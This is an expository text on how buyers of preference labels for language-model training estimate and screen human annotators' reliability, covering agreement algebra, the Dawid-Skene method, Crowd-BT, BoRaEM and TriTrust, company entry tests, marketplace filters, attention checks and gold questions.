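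A third annotator can break the tie. Suppose that each pair has one right answer, that each annotator has a fixed chance of giving it, called their accuracy, and that their errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra turns this into a product:

$$2a_{12}-1 = (2\alpha_1-1)(2\alpha_2-1)$$

where $a_{12}$ is the agreement rate of annotators 1 and 2, and $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are their accuracies. The left-hand side is their kappa.

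Now suppose that annotators A and B agree on 74% of pairs, A and C on 54%, and B and C on 53%. The kappas are 0.48, 0.08 and 0.06. Multiplying the two that involve A and dividing by the one that doesn't leaves the square of A's term:

$$(2\alpha_A-1)^2 = \frac{0.48 \times 0.08}{0.06} = 0.64$$

So A's term is 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. B's term is 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which means 80% accuracy, and C's is 0.08/0.8 = 0.1, which means 55%. The buyer has found, without seeing any correct answers, that C does hardly better than chance.

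The square root also has a negative solution. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 45% produce the same agreement rates, because people who are reliably wrong agree with one another as often as people who are reliably right, so the buyer has to assume that most annotators do better than chance. When one annotator's labels carry little information, small changes in the agreement rates can also change the estimates a lot. If B and C had agreed on 52% of pairs instead of 53%, A's estimated accuracy would have been 99%. At 51%, the equations would have had no valid solution.

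The raters in *AttuneBench* are an example of the last case. Their pairwise kappas, by the shortcut, are 0.22, 0.25 and −0.02, and no three accuracies can produce two positive products and one negative one. The closest possible fit gives 100% accuracy to the rater in both positive pairs and about 61% and 63% to the other two, who should then have agreed with each other on nearly 53% of comparisons. They agreed on 49.1%. Chance could explain that difference, since they shared a few hundred comparisons. It is also possible that the raters had different tastes, and that the rater in both positive pairs shared some tastes with each of the others. The two who agreed least were a woman aged 18 to 24 with anxiety and a man aged 25 to 34 with no diagnoses, the pair *AttuneBench* describes as furthest apart demographically.

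A large project has hundreds of annotators whose work partly overlaps, and solving for them three at a time would waste most of the data. The standard method for the general case comes from *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979). Dawid and Skene studied medical records, where several people may record different answers for one patient and nobody knows the true one. Their method describes each annotator with a table of probabilities instead of a single accuracy. The entry $C_{tk}$ is the chance that the annotator gives label $k$ when the true label is $t$, so the table can show that someone makes one kind of mistake more often than another.

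The calculation starts from a rough guess, such as the majority vote, and alternates between two steps. The first step takes the annotators' tables as given and works out how probable each possible answer is for every item. If $\pi_t$ is the share of all items whose true label is $t$, and $y_{ij}$ is the label that annotator $j$ gave to item $i$, then

$$\gamma_{it} \propto \pi_t \prod_j C^{(j)}_{t,\,y_{ij}}$$

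is the probability that $t$ is the true label for item $i$, up to a scaling factor that makes the probabilities add to 1. The second step takes these probabilities as given and recalculates the tables (and the shares $\pi_t$). An annotator's new $C_{tk}$ is the fraction of items with true label $t$ to which they gave label $k$, with each item counting in proportion to $\gamma_{it}$. The two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

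With A, B and C, suppose the first step already uses the accuracies of 90%, 80% and 55%, and that A picks response 1 while B and C pick response 2. The odds in favour of response 1 are

$$\frac{0.9}{0.1}\times\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times\frac{0.45}{0.55} \approx 1.84$$

which is a probability of about 65%. A outvotes the other two. In the second step A gets credit for 0.65 of a correct label on this item, and B and C get 0.35 each.

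Starting from the majority vote shows why the two steps must be repeated. On a large set of pairs, A would side with the majority 87.5% of the time, B 86.5% and C 66.5%. C's figure is too high because C is always in the majority when A and B differ. One round of the two steps lowers the estimate for C to 59%. The estimates for A and B separate much more slowly and take many more rounds to reach 90% and 80%. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", although the slowness hardly matters on a modern computer.

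The multiplication in the first step assumes that the errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) states this assumption and uses the method to combine two language models' classifications of code comments. Two annotators give too few equations to solve for their tables, so the researchers anchored the calculation with 400 items labelled by people. A buyer with only two annotators per pair, and no chain of other annotators linking them, would have to do something similar.

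### Applying the method to preference labels

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied Dawid and Skene's method to preference data in which annotators choose one response, the other, or a tie. For each annotator, they averaged the chances of a correct label across the three true labels to get a reliability score. The mean score among MultiPref's 227 annotators was 0.646, and most scored between 0.5 and 0.8.

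These scores are easy to misread. With three labels, a random guesser scores about 0.33, not 0.5. The average also gives ties the same weight as the other two labels, even if ties are rare, so somebody who got every clear pair right but never used the tie label would score (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 mainly belonged to people who had labelled very few pairs, so a buyer who removed the lowest scorers would mostly have removed newcomers.

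One way to avoid misjudging annotators who have few labels is to start from an assumption about how reliable annotators usually are and revise it as data comes in. *E³mo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for recognising emotions, starts from a range of likely reliabilities that averages 83%, so an annotator with three odd labels keeps a respectable score. It also estimates reliability separately for each emotional dimension, since an annotator may judge one well and another badly. The paper warns that these scores are a model's estimates, not independent measurements of accuracy.

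Huang and colleagues then used their estimates in training, replacing the majority vote with the most probable label and giving less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. They trained a version of Llama 3 on MultiPref with direct preference optimisation, and these changes raised its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, from 43.7% to 46.6%. The same changes lowered a Qwen model's win rate from 78.2% to 77.1%. Most of their other comparisons favoured the new method, some by a wide margin.

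It's doubtful how much of this gain came from knowing which annotators were reliable. Huang and colleagues' second dataset, a version of HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated the first label listed for each pair as one person's, the second as another's, and so on. The method brought gains there too. Huang and colleagues argue that these six made-up annotators behave differently enough for their labels to be informative. A simpler explanation for part of the gain is that the method classifies many more pairs as ties (29% of MultiPref instead of 12%) and drops them from training, which would remove contested pairs regardless of who had labelled them.

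They also argue that the method treats annotators fairly when their pairs are unusually ambiguous, because it estimates the true preferences and the annotators' reliabilities together. This seems too optimistic, because the probability table has no entry for a pair's difficulty. An annotator who gets mostly pairs on which people split 60 to 40 will often disagree with colleagues, and the method has to attribute some of that disagreement to the annotator's unreliability.

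### Scoring responses and annotators together

For comparisons there is a natural measure of difficulty, namely the gap between the two responses' scores in the Bradley-Terry formula. Crowd-BT, a model that Chen and colleagues published in 2013, uses it. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give its formula. If $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry curve, an annotator with competence $\beta$ chooses response 1 with probability

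$$\beta\,\sigma(r_1-r_2) + (1-\beta)\,\sigma(r_2-r_1)$$

When $\beta = 1$, this is the ordinary formula. When $\beta = \frac12$, the annotator flips a coin, and when $\beta = 0$, the annotator chooses as if every preference were reversed. The formula is equivalent to the coin-flip model with $\eta = 2\beta - 1$, except that it also allows negative attention rates. Crowd-BT estimates the scores from everybody's comparisons, then each annotator's competence from the scores, and alternates between the two steps as Dawid and Skene's method does. According to Shejole and colleagues, it needs some gold questions to start.

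Their own method, BoRaEM, does without gold questions. It uses the flattened version of the formula, $\sigma(\beta(r_1-r_2))$, and lets $\beta$ run from −1 for somebody who systematically reverses their preferences to 1 for an ideal annotator. Each round updates an annotator's competence as

$$\beta = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{2\sum_i \kappa_i d_i^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the score of the response that the annotator chose in comparison $i$, minus the score of the one they rejected. The $\kappa_i$ here are weights of at most ¼ that the method recalculates each round; they have nothing to do with Cohen's kappa. Choosing a response that is three points better adds 3 to the top line, and choosing one that is a point worse takes away 1. For a random clicker the gains and losses cancel, so $\beta$ ends up near 0.

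An annotator who labels 100 pairs, each with a gap of 1 point, gets a competence of about 1 for choosing the higher-scoring response 73 times, about 0.4 for choosing it 60 times, and −1 for choosing it 27 times. The annotator isn't penalized for the 27 minority choices in the first case, because under the formula a perfect annotator would make about that many. Dawid and Skene's method, which allows only one right answer for each pair, would count many of them as errors.

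Doubling every score and halving every competence leaves the predictions unchanged, so Shejole and colleagues fix the spread of the scores. This makes the competences comparable only with one another. A workforce that skims clear pairs produces the same data as a careful workforce judging closer pairs. The method can therefore identify the worst annotators in a group but can't detect that the whole group is skimming.

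Another obstacle is that both methods rank a fixed list of items and need each item to appear in several comparisons. A typical preference dataset contains tens of thousands of responses, many of which appear only once or a few times. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, avoid this problem by using a reward model to supply the scores. Their method, TriTrust, learns a trust value for each annotator while training the reward model, so annotators need not have labelled any of the same pairs. The trust value plays the role of $\beta$. Labels from someone with positive trust count normally, labels from someone near zero hardly count, and the method reverses the labels of someone with negative trust. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on simulated control tasks, not chatbots. They also survey methods for language models, including RE-PO, which estimates each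 annotator's reliability and the chance that each label is correct, then weights the training by both.

TriTrust has the same ambiguity as the example of three annotators with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 55%. Reversing all of the reward model's preferences and the sign of every trust value would fit the labels just as well. Hosseini and colleagues explain that training starts with equal weight on every annotator and a reward model that does not yet favour either response, so the model first moves towards the majority's labels. Annotators whose labels match the model's preferences then gain trust. When reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones, the method found the right direction in about 99% of their synthetic tests. But it gives more trust to annotators who agree with the majority, whether or not the majority is right.

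### Shared biases and coherent minorities

According to Ghafouri and colleagues, one hidden assumption of RLHF is that combining the labels of people who disagree recovers a true signal. They don't reject the assumption outright, but think it holds better for some tasks and annotators than for others. All the methods above depend on some form of it. It fails in two ways that matter for screening because both give careful annotators bad scores.

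Suppose that A and B always choose the longer response, while C reads both responses and always chooses the better one. The longer response is better in 60% of pairs, so A and B always agree with each other, and each agrees with C 60% of the time. Kappa is 1 between A and B, and 0.2 between C and each of them. From these values, the equations for three annotators give accuracies of 100% for A and B and 60% for C. The true accuracies are 60% for A and B and 100% for C. The equations fit the kappas exactly, so the calculation shows no sign of the error. Hiring more annotators who choose by length would make the wrong conclusion look better supported.

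A and B don't make independent errors, but a buyer who suspects a particular bias can build it into the model. Shejole and colleagues describe FactorBT, a variant from 2019 that estimates how strongly each annotator responds to features that shouldn't matter, such as a response's position on the screen. This works well for position, which isn't a good reason to prefer a response. It works less well for length, because some people want the detail, and it doesn't address biases the buyer hasn't thought of.

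Ten careful annotators might choose the same response on 80% of pairs and disagree on the other 20%, which concern requests on the edge of what a chatbot should help with. On those pairs, seven always prefer the helpful reply and three always prefer the refusal. Dawid and Skene's method will treat the majority's choice as correct, giving the seven an accuracy of 100% and the three an accuracy of 80%. An annotator with an attention rate of 0.6, who chooses at random on 40% of the same pairs, would also score 80%. A buyer who looks only at the reliability scores can't tell the three careful annotators from the inattentive one.

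The full set of agreement rates would show the difference. Two people with independent errors and accuracies of 80% should agree on 68% of pairs, since $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. The three dissenters agree with one another on every pair. So before treating low scores as a sign of carelessness, a buyer could check whether the low scorers agree with each other more than the model predicts. This check finds the groups but doesn't show which of them is right. In a larger version of the first example, it would separate the people who judge by length from the people who read, but the buyer would still have to look at the responses to tell which group was which.

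Signed trust values can harm a minority more than removal would. If the whole dataset consisted of borderline requests, the three annotators who prefer refusals would contradict the majority nearly every time. TriTrust would give them negative trust and reverse their labels, so each careful preference for a refusal would count as a vote for the helpful reply. That would be right for saboteurs, but it is harsher on sincere dissenters than removing them, which would only leave their votes uncounted.

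Crowd-PrefRL, a method mentioned by Hosseini and colleagues, can identify minority viewpoints, but in its tests every user labelled every query. Buyers of labels seldom pay for that much repetition. In OpenAI's summaries project, most pairs got a single label, and only 10 to 20% of each annotator's work came from a pool shared with other annotators.

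## Tests before an annotator is hired

A new applicant has not yet labelled items that other people have also labelled, so agreement cannot be used to estimate their reliability. Many buyers therefore give applicants a test and accept labels only from those who pass. Applicants may have to compare pairs, write something, or answer questions about a subject. In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had chosen their annotators, and only one of them had selected people by agreement.

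### Two opposite choices in 2022

OpenAI found its InstructGPT annotators through Upwork and Scale AI. Earlier projects of this kind had mostly dealt with summaries, but these annotators would judge whatever customers had typed, including sexual, violent and political material. The researchers wanted people who would notice such material and respond to it well, so they assessed candidates in four ways.

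OpenAI's researchers first collected prompts and responses, some of which were likely to provoke strong negative feelings, and flagged the sensitive ones. They then measured how often each candidate flagged the same ones. Candidates also ranked several responses to customers' prompts, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own. In a writing exercise, candidates answered a few sensitive prompts that called for nuance, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. OpenAI wanted a team that covered many groups, but the researchers explained that they could not legally hire contractors by demographic criteria.

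The soft cutoffs were 75% agreement on both flagging and rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The researchers used their judgement to make the final choice, because they could not score candidates' descriptions of their own knowledge in the same way. The 75% mark for rankings seems demanding, since researchers in OpenAI's earlier summaries project agreed with one another on only 73% of pairs. If the ranking test was about as hard, a typical researcher would have had roughly an even chance of passing it.

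Bai and colleagues at Anthropic let US workers on Mechanical Turk start without an agreement test if they held the Masters qualification, which Amazon gives to workers with strong records. The researchers had also tried the general and international pools and thought the data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic study. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations with the model, judged them for sophistication and variety, and listed "select" workers to keep. They also banned a few people whose data was very poor. They vetted freelancers from Upwork in a similarly light way, and the select group grew to around 30, about half from each platform.

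The researchers assessed workers who had already supplied much of the data, so this screening was closer to a trial period than an entry test. It saved a lot of effort because the researchers could concentrate on the few people who mattered most to the dataset.

Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by agreement, partly because they guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations would also judge responses better. Writing was also easier to assess than labels, and they hoped that a large, varied dataset would be about as cost-effective as a smaller one checked more intensively.

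Anthropic's researchers tried asking crowdworkers to review one another's comparisons, but the agreement scores were misleading. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between responses became harder, so people who often raised difficult topics tended to get lower scores. Filtering by those scores would have penalized some of the people Anthropic most wanted to keep. Frequent updates to the model also kept changing the responses under review.

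The guess that good writers are generally good judges remained largely untested, and one of Anthropic's own results counts against it. The researchers considered using people's performance as reviewers to predict how good their conversations were, but found that the two matched poorly. The result isn't decisive, because the reviewing scores were unreliable. Bai and colleagues also report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work, so good writing didn't guarantee careful checking.

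The agreement rates in the previous section can't show which selection method works better, because Anthropic's compares crowdworkers with researchers and OpenAI's compares annotators with one another. The companies also used different tasks, models, instructions and labour pools, and Anthropic's workforce changed during the project. Neither company ran a fair experiment, which would divide one pool of applicants at random, select from each half by a different method, and have everyone selected label the same pairs.

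The nearest thing to a control group is OpenAI's second set of annotators, who took no screening test. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did, which does not support the idea that the test raised agreement. The test may still have selected people who were better at handling sensitive text, which was its main purpose.

### Longer tests and stricter marks

Meta set a much longer examination for its Llama 2 models. The appendix to *Llama 2* (2023) describes four tests:

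| Test | Content | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, in 50 minutes | 90% on the first part, then an average score of 4 on the other two |
| Guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics and ranking answers, including two written answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the writing |
| Quality | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | Agreement with the team on more than 26 |
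| Production | Responses to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average score above 4 |

For the quality test, several team members answered the questions first, and candidates had to match the team's preferences on at least 27 of the 31 questions (87%). That is well above OpenAI's soft cutoff, but the two cutoffs aren't directly comparable because one team may have chosen easier questions.

People who labelled preferences may not have had to pass all these tests. Chalkidis links the tests to writing example answers and says it is unknown whether they applied to preference labelling. *Llama 2* says only that the assessment selected annotators for "our different data collection tasks". The ranking questions suggest that preference labelling was one of those tasks, but Meta could have used different combinations of tests for different tasks.

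Another Meta team built a much shorter test. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe a way of generating training examples from web pages. They needed people to compare their model's answers with those of other models. One reason they give for selecting these people rigorously is Anthropic's experience with Mechanical Turk, where workers are fast but quality can suffer.

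The researchers took 200 prompts from Reddit and Stack Exchange and had a language model write two responses to each. Four team members each recorded which response they preferred, or that neither was significantly better. The researchers kept ten pairs on which all four preferred the same response. They avoided pairs with an obvious answer, so that candidates would have to read both responses closely.

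Candidates had to agree with the researchers on more than 85% of the ten pairs, with a "neither" counting as half a match. They also had to explain each choice, and the researchers rejected people whose explanations were nonsensical or incoherent. The researchers selected 29 of 1,000 applicants.

These 29 people evaluated finished models and did not supply preference labels for training. A study can manage with a few dozen evaluators, but a company that needs a million labels may not be able to turn away 97% of applicants. Chalkidis puts the number of comparisons collected for Llama 2 at about 1.4 million.

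### How much ten questions can tell

With ten questions, "more than 85%" amounts to a score of at least 9. Suppose a candidate would agree with the researchers on a share $p$ of all the questions of this kind that they could have set. Ignoring the "neither" option, the chance of scoring 9 or 10 is

$$P(\text{pass}) = 10p^9(1-p) + p^{10}$$

The first term covers the ten ways to miss one question, and the second covers a perfect score. The table compares this with a test that requires 27 out of 31, as Meta's quality test did.

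| Candidate's true agreement rate | Passes with 9 of 10 | Passes with 27 of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 81% |
| 80% | 38% | 23% |
| 75% | 24% | 8% |
| 50% | 1% | about 0.002% |

The ten-question test is good at excluding people who guess, but about a quarter of candidates with a true accuracy of 90% fail it, and about a quarter of those with a true accuracy of 75% pass. Both errors are less common with the longer test.

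Who passes also depends on who applies. If 1,000 people apply, of whom 100 have a true rate of 90%, 400 have a rate of 75%, and 500 guess, then on average about 74 people from the first group would pass, 98 from the second and 5 from the third. More than half of those who passed would have a true rate of 75%, despite scoring at least 90% on the test. Reading the written reasons might catch the five guessers, but mediocre candidates would probably be harder to spot.

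Retakes make the problem worse. Someone with a true rate of 75% who can try three different versions of the test has a 57% chance of passing at least one. Requiring candidates to pass several tests has the opposite effect. A candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of four tests has a 41% chance of passing them all, assuming luck on each test is independent. A long assessment like Meta's may therefore reject many good candidates if each stage has a high pass mark.

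To distinguish a true rate of 90% from one of 75%, with at most a 5% chance of error in either direction, a buyer would need about 70 questions. At the speeds in the code-comparison pilots from the first section, those questions would take nearly 12 hours with written reasons and about 45 minutes without, but without the reasons the buyer would not see how candidates think. These times are only a rough guide, because code is probably slower to compare than ordinary chat responses.

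The choice of questions matters as much as their number. Suppose candidates must match the researchers' choice on at least 9 of 10 pairs, and 95% of careful people prefer that choice on each pair. Under the coin-flip model of inattention, a fully careful candidate would pass about 91% of the time, and someone who guesses on half the pairs would pass about 19% of the time. If the test used ordinary, contested pairs, on which only 73% of careful people might agree with the researchers, a fully careful candidate would pass just 20% of the time.

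This is a good reason to use pairs on which the researchers are unanimous, but four people are a small panel. They would all choose the same response in about one in eight toss-ups, or 25 out of 200, so some unanimous pairs may be much closer than they look. The researchers may also agree because they share a professional taste, in which case a careful outsider could fail for not sharing it. Under Coyne's extension model, where annotators stand in for the designers, that would be an acceptable reason to reject someone.

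### Filters on the marketplaces

Before anyone takes a test, a buyer can use a marketplace's records to limit who may apply. The most common filter is the approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that buyers accepted. Li and colleagues required a rate of at least 99%, at least 1,000 approved tasks, and a location in one of six English-speaking countries. They initially required the Masters qualification too, but dropped it after finding that Masters workers cost more and did not produce significantly better work. Anthropic's less favourable view of the general pool is consistent with this finding, because Li and colleagues still applied their other filters.

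*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with help from language models, recruited people on Prolific with approval rates of 95% or more, English as a first language and some college education. The researchers used four examples with very high agreement from an earlier round as test questions. If candidates must get all four right, someone who answers such questions correctly 90% of the time has only a 66% chance of passing, and someone who does so 75% of the time has a 32% chance.

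*VisJudge-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for judging charts and other visualizations, used more detailed filters. Annotators needed an approval rate of at least 97%, between 100 and 10,000 approved projects, a bachelor's degree, native English and a project completed in the past 180 days. The researchers also required them to be between 20 and 50 years old, to keep the pool "cognitively active and professionally engaged". That is a weak reason to exclude everyone over 50, particularly when the buyer could test the relevant ability directly.

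Approval rates are easy to use because the marketplace already has them, but they are weak evidence of skill at preference labelling. A worker can build a perfect record by transcribing receipts, and some buyers may approve nearly everything because checking costs them more than the task is worth. On the other hand, a worker with 1,000 approvals and 11 rejections has a rate of 98.9% and falls below a 99% cutoff, though all 11 rejections could come from one dispute with one buyer. Newcomers cannot meet a 1,000-task requirement, however good their judgement is.

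### Testing knowledge

When the work calls for expertise, a buyer can test for it directly. *A Good Talk Does not Look Like a Summary, It Teaches You!* (2026), which evaluates videos that present research papers, required annotators to answer seven of ten background questions about a paper's subject before judging a video of it. The researchers did this for twenty papers and told candidates to rely only on their own knowledge. They used the test to ensure that a low rating reflected poor teaching rather than the viewer's lack of background.

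This kind of test avoids the main difficulty with agreement tests. Background questions have right answers, so a candidate can pass without sharing the researchers' tastes. But the test is so short that someone who could answer 80% of the possible questions would pass only about 88% of the time, and someone who could answer half would still pass 17% of the time. The researchers say they chose the threshold partly to avoid losing too many annotators. Annotators also need more than knowledge, since an expert can know a subject well and still compare two explanations of it carelessly.

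Other projects rely on credentials, such as the master's degree that Lv and colleagues required. Earning a degree involves far more assessment than a ten-question test, but the degree may be in the wrong subject, and it doesn't show how closely the annotator will read.

Some newer projects test candidates on tasks close to the real work. *PLLuM* (2025) describes a family of Polish language models whose developers hired annotators through a contractor. Candidates rated model responses on a five-point scale for qualities such as factual correctness, safety and fairness, and rewrote responses that were wrong or incomplete. Those who passed went through a calibration phase, and only those who agreed sufficiently with expert labels moved on to live work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) collected preferences from people with varied views. Its annotators first had to complete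 ten practice conversations with the same structure as the real ones.

The Polish project also handled sensitive material differently from OpenAI. It gave all prompts on controversial, toxic or adversarial topics to annotators affiliated with NASK, a Polish research institute, who had received extra training. The other annotators therefore didn't need to be good at handling these topics, but a small group with one employer decided how the models should respond to the most contested requests.

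### What happens after the test

An entry test measures what a candidate can do while trying to get the job. Once hired, the same person may put in less effort, especially if paid by the task. Someone who agrees with the researchers on 95% of clear pairs when paying full attention will agree on about 73% if they guess on half, and their entry score won't reflect the drop. Fatigue has a similar effect, and a test of ten comparisons gives little idea of how a person will read the two-hundredth pair of the day.

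Conditions can change after hiring, as they did in the procedure used by Li and colleagues. Candidates had to explain every choice during the test, which made it hard to answer without reading, but feedback was optional in the live task. The test could not establish whether annotators stayed as careful once they were hired.

A test also can't establish who will do the work. A person can pass and then let a relative use the account, or can pay someone else to take the test. A candidate can also give the questions to a chatbot, which will produce a label and a coherent reason for it. Reading the reasons is therefore probably less useful than it was in 2023, when Li and colleagues were mainly looking for nonsense.

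Even an honest and consistent annotator may stop matching the standard if it changes. OpenAI revised its instructions to annotators throughout the InstructGPT project. Chalkidis points out that annotators had to prioritise helpfulness when labelling the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A candidate's agreement with the researchers under one set of priorities is weaker evidence of how well they will apply the other.

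### How little developers disclose

Most of the company pass marks described here date from 2022 and 2023, and it's unclear whether any are still in use. When Chalkidis surveyed the documents for six model families in 2025, he found detailed early accounts for OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama. Later documents for these three families contained far less information or none. He found nothing about how OpenAI selected annotators for GPT-4 or later models, and for Llama 3 and 4 he found nothing comparable to the Llama 2 tests. The documents for Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen had no information on the subject, and the Gemini reports offered only general statements about diversity and good practice.

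Secrecy is one possible explanation, but Chalkidis puts more weight on others: companies now write mainly about reasoning and new abilities, may have little new to report about human feedback, and use more AI-generated data. These could explain why a technical report spends fewer pages on annotators, but not why it leaves out a pass mark, which would take one sentence.

Academic researchers disclose more, though not consistently. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers often reported annotators' expertise and how they were recruited, but frequently left out their training, pay and language proficiency, as well as values for agreement between annotators. Reporting improved over the period. Gaps were especially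 common in studies that evaluated models. The researchers searched for papers likely to involve annotation, so their figures don't describe the whole field. The language model's extractions matched the researchers' agreed answers only moderately well, about as well as two human readers matched each other.

Companies may also disclose little about screening because vendors do much of the hiring. If the data work platforms that supply Anthropic's workers also set the entry tests, an outsider would need both the platforms' pass marks and Anthropic's instructions to know how those workers got the job.

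## Spot checks during the work

An annotator can pass an entry test and later stop reading the items, so buyers keep checking during the work. They can mix test items with ordinary ones, ask for written reasons, re-label part of the work, show an annotator the same pair twice, or look at the speed and pattern of an annotator's clicks.

Companies seldom say how they check crowdworkers during the work. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is an exception. It describes Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons made by 3,603 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in two rounds in 2025. A labelling platform supplied the workers and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At each turn of a conversation, they chose the best of four responses. Meta told them to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might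 value, so it could hardly judge them by how often they agreed with its staff or with one another. It relied mainly on attention tests and reviews of the workers' written reasons.

### Attention tests

In a Community Alignment attention test, only one of the four responses was relevant to the prompt. If the prompt asked for an essay for a school science project, for example, one response was an essay, and the others were a recipe, a joke and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who reads the responses will pick the essay, whatever their tastes or politics.

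Attention tests made up 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase, when each annotator had to complete ten practice conversations. Meta removed people who failed two or more tests. It also divided annotators into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language, and a queue could start the real work only when its members had passed at least 85% of their combined attention tests.

Neither rule looks very strict. At a rate of 9.4%, ten tasks contain about one attention test, so hardly anyone could have failed twice unless some trainees did extra tasks or got more than their share of tests. The queue's pass mark was also lenient, because someone who picks one of four responses at random passes a quarter of the time. If 400 people in a queue always pass and 100 click at random, the queue scores exactly 85%.

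The queue rule may have been more useful for finding problems that affected a whole country. For example, Meta gave everyone the instructions in English, so a low score in the Hindi queue could have meant that people there had trouble following them.

More tests per person would make the individual rule stronger. Someone who clicks at random on half of all tasks fails 37.5% of these tests. This person has a 14% chance of failing both tests if there are two, and a 94% chance of failing at least two if there are ten.

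Extra tests don't catch skimmers, though, because a glance at the first line of each response is enough to tell an essay from a recipe. Annotators can also pass if they lack the knowledge to judge a response, have misread the guidelines, or always prefer the longest answer.

### Reviewing written reasons

During training, annotators also had to explain every choice. Meta-trained auditors and the vendor's managers rated a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality, and a queue needed at least 85% rated medium or high to move on. Once the real work started, Meta asked for explanations on 28% of annotations and ran similar audits.

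One annotator wrote that they preferred a response for its "measured advice and recognizing each child develops at their own pace". An auditor can check whether the response gives measured advice and mentions how children develop, even if they disagree that it was the best of the four. Written reasons are therefore better than agreement rates for distinguishing an annotator who honestly disagrees from one who didn't read the responses. They can also show that an annotator misread a guideline, for example if the annotator writes that they chose the response most people would like.

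Annotators can pass this check by guessing first and writing a reason afterward. Most responses from a modern chatbot have something good about them, so an annotator who picked one at random can then find a strength to mention. The check then shows that they read one response, but not that they compared it with the others.

It also partly tests writing. Community Alignment's annotators had to write their reasons in English, even if the conversation was in Italian or Portuguese, so that the vendor's managers could audit every country. The vendor had screened everyone for some English proficiency, but a careful annotator with limited English could still get a low rating for a clumsy sentence. Using a translation tool to fix the sentence might make it look copied or AI-written, and Meta removed people for both.

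Reasons also take a lot of time, because they are much slower to write than labels are to enter, and somebody then has to read them. Meta's audit of the training phase covered a random sample of more than 1,000 conversations. If all 3,603 annotators did ten each, there were about 36,000 conversations, so a sample close to 1,000 would be under 3% of the total, or about 140 per queue. That is enough to judge a queue, but most annotators would have started the real work with none of their reasons audited.

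### Gold questions

An attention test is the easiest kind of gold question. Harder ones can also catch skimmers. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) describes the usual procedure, which is to mix gold questions with the regular ones so that workers can't tell them apart. The buyer then scores each worker on the gold questions alone.

With preference labels, the difficulty is finding questions that require careful reading and still have a known answer. One source is items on which people have already agreed, such as the four test questions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, but then the buyer has to pay several people to label the same items first. Liu and colleagues, in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, propose letting an existing reward model choose the questions. The reward model scores both responses in each unlabelled pair, and the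 Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap into a predicted probability $\hat p$ that people prefer response 1. The certainty of the prediction is

$$c = 2\left|\hat p - \tfrac12\right|$$

which runs from 0 for a toss-up to 1 for a foregone conclusion. The buyer takes the pairs with the highest certainty as gold questions. Liu and colleagues tried a public reward model on six preference datasets, and on most of them its prediction matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. They suggest that human experts could go through the selected pairs before use.

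They then compared these questions with a common survey attention check, in which the question itself includes an instruction to pick a certain answer. They asked 90 people on Prolific to select the safer response in each of nine pairs from a publicly available safety dataset. Two of the pairs were gold questions. For 45 people, these two looked like the others. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt that announced an attention check and gave the response to select. The required answer was random, so some people had to select the more harmful response. Everyone earned a fixed fee and knew in advance that they would get a bonus half as large for answering the gold questions correctly.

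Liu and colleagues used accuracy on the other seven pairs as the measure of how well people had really worked:

| Gold questions | Accuracy of people who got both right | Accuracy of people who missed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary-looking, chosen by a reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

They conclude that ordinary-looking questions are better at picking out good annotators. This is plausible, because an instruction only tests whether someone reached the end of the prompt, while an ordinary-looking question makes them compare the responses. However, the experiment is too small to show it. The two gaps differ by about 4 points, which could easily come from chance. The standard error of that difference would be more than 5 points even if the 45 people in each arm had split in the ideal proportion between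 passing and failing and all their answers were independent.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that ordinary-looking questions affect annotators' behavior more. The gaps can't show whether this is true, because they measure how well a test sorts people who have already done the work. Testing whether one kind of question makes people more careful would require comparing the average accuracy of all 45 people in one arm with that of all 45 in the other.

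There is also a circularity in how the researchers chose the seven ordinary pairs. They kept only pairs on which another reward model gave the dataset's preferred response a probability above 90%. The experiment therefore shows that people who agree with one reward model on two pairs tend to agree with another on seven more. In one of the pairs, a user asked for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response said there were no legal ways, while the other mentioned works in the public domain and rules on educational use. A careful person could think either response was safer, but the scoring allowed only one answer.

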